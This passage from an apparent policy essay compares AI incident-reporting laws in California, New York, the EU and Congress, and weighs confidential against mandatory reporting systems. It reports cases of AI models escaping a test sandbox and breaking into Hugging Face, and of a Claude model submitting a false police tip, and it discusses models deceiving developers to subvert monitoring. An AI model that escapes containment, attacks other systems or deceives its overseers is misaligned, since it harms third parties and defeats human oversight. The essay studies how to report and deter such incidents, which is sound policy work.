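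The actions that AISI found took place between 25 and 28 July. The fourth incident that Anthropic disclosed in September dated from January. It involved the same contractor as the first three, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All of these incidents came before the August changes, so they are not evidence that the changes failed.

Anthropic's October report on unintended actions in its evaluations and internal use included another case from July, in which a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". This case also predates the August changes. But Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October,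 which suggests it no longer considered the earlier controls sufficient.

An authority would have to wait before judging whether the repairs worked. If a company takes two months to find its incidents, its record for the most recent two months will always look too good.

### Reporting duties in California, New York, the EU and Congress

A legal duty to report discourages silence, but only about incidents that the law covers. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the American state laws may not have covered even OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law all define a "critical safety incident" the same way. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives two days after OpenAI's announcement, is broader.

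| Law or bill | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Three kinds of incident that cause actual harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public-records requests |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | A state office |
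| EU, AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office, under the Act's confidentiality rules |
| US Congress, FRONTIER bill | Stolen model weights, deception of the developer, loss of control, or catastrophic harm | 72 hours | The Department of Commerce, through a confidential channel |

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so only California's deception category could apply. According to Arnold and Llerena, that category covers only cases where a model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They think OpenAI's case might meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets the last one.

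KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the law more carefully and say the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking. On either reading, a company's lawyers could find a respectable reason not to report.

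They would also risk little if they were wrong. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, the same as the fine in Tarnside's case. If Tarnside had to report publicly, removing that fine would reduce the expected cost of hiding an incident only from $4.6 million to $4.4 million.

The FRONTIER bill comes closer to covering the July incidents because three of its four triggers don't require harm. A model that escapes a test and attacks another company would probably count as a loss of control, although the bill could state this more clearly. The case for including Anthropic's incidents is weaker, since the company says its models never deliberately tried to escape. The bill would also override the reporting rules in the three state laws. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session starts in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

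The EU's definition of a serious incident also centres on harm, including serious damage to property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

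None of these measures requires developers to announce incidents publicly. This should encourage reporting because it keeps R low, but a rival with the same fault may never hear about it unless the authority passes on what it learned. California's law provides for yearly summaries that leave out company names, but a developer with an open test network needs to know sooner.

The Cruise case shows that the content of a report matters too. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short description. The FRONTIER bill would require the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but would give officials no new power to demand documents. The European Commission can demand them. Without such a power, an authority may not find out what a company left out of its report.

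Failing to report an incident is riskier for a company when its employees might report it. California protects whistleblowers at AI developers. The FRONTIER bill would let members of the public, including employees, submit confidential reports, but it wouldn't protect those employees from dismissal.

### One reporting system or several

Wei and Heim examined nine American industries and found that few reporting systems work well both for learning from failures and for punishing them. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. A body without regulatory powers, like NASA, could collect confidential reports, and a regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious harm.

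The confidential system would be especially useful for near misses, which are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. If Tarnside discovered an open connection before any model had used it, a report could help the rival that uses the same contractor avoid a break-in.

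In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a single system in which developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while developers, users and others could report less serious ones voluntarily. A company that reported promptly and honestly would not be punished unless it had been wilfully negligent. It might also receive benefits such as technical help or data about incidents elsewhere in the industry.

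The two proposals agree on most points but leave different gaps. Under Wei and Heim's separation, a confidential body could learn about Tarnside's open network but have no power to make Tarnside close it. Gailmard and colleagues' safe harbour could solve this if a company lost its protection for failing to make the repair, as under the EPA's Audit Policy. Tarnside would then have a reason to report and to finish the repair. The safe harbour would still do little when the repair costs $30 million, because it removes the fine but not that cost.

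Gailmard and colleagues want to start with a short list of reportable incidents because too many reports can overwhelm an agency. Arnold and Llerena want a broader duty to report anything likely to change the government's understanding of a risk. If that duty covered near misses, even the few frontier developers could produce too many reports, because they run so many tests. Arnold and Llerena's suggestion of periodic reports would help. Developers could report a break-in within days and summarise their near misses every few months.

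A reporting trigger needs to be clear as well as broad. Wei and Heim describe state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. On average, these laws reduced complaints about identity theft by about 10 per cent, possibly because companies took more care. But where the law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13 per cent fall in complaints about data breaches. Mandatory reporting to a regulator can therefore improve safety even when companies fear punishment, provided that they can't easily classify their incidents as exempt.

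Confidentiality will be harder to achieve for AI than for aviation, where a pilot whose name is removed from a report could be any of hundreds of thousands. If Tarnside's name were removed from a report about an unreleased model, only a handful of candidates would remain, and engineers at rival companies could probably guess the right one. An authority could delay some details or combine several reports, but both make the warning less useful.

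Reports should also include how much each company tests because, as Gailmard and colleagues point out, an incident count is a poor measure of risk without that information. Suppose Tarnside reports five incidents from 50,000 tests and a rival reports two from 5,000. The rival's incident rate is four times as high, even though it reported fewer incidents.

The hardest problem for both tools is a company that prefers not to know about its incidents. Wei and Heim note that companies may keep fewer records if they fear that a court will see them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on what a risk assessment finds, a company can avoid the duty by doing a worse assessment or none, so they want minimum standards for assessments. A company could likewise avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. If a law required developers to keep their test records and search them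 regularly, failing to do so would itself be a breach, and an inspector could check for it without first knowing about a break-in.
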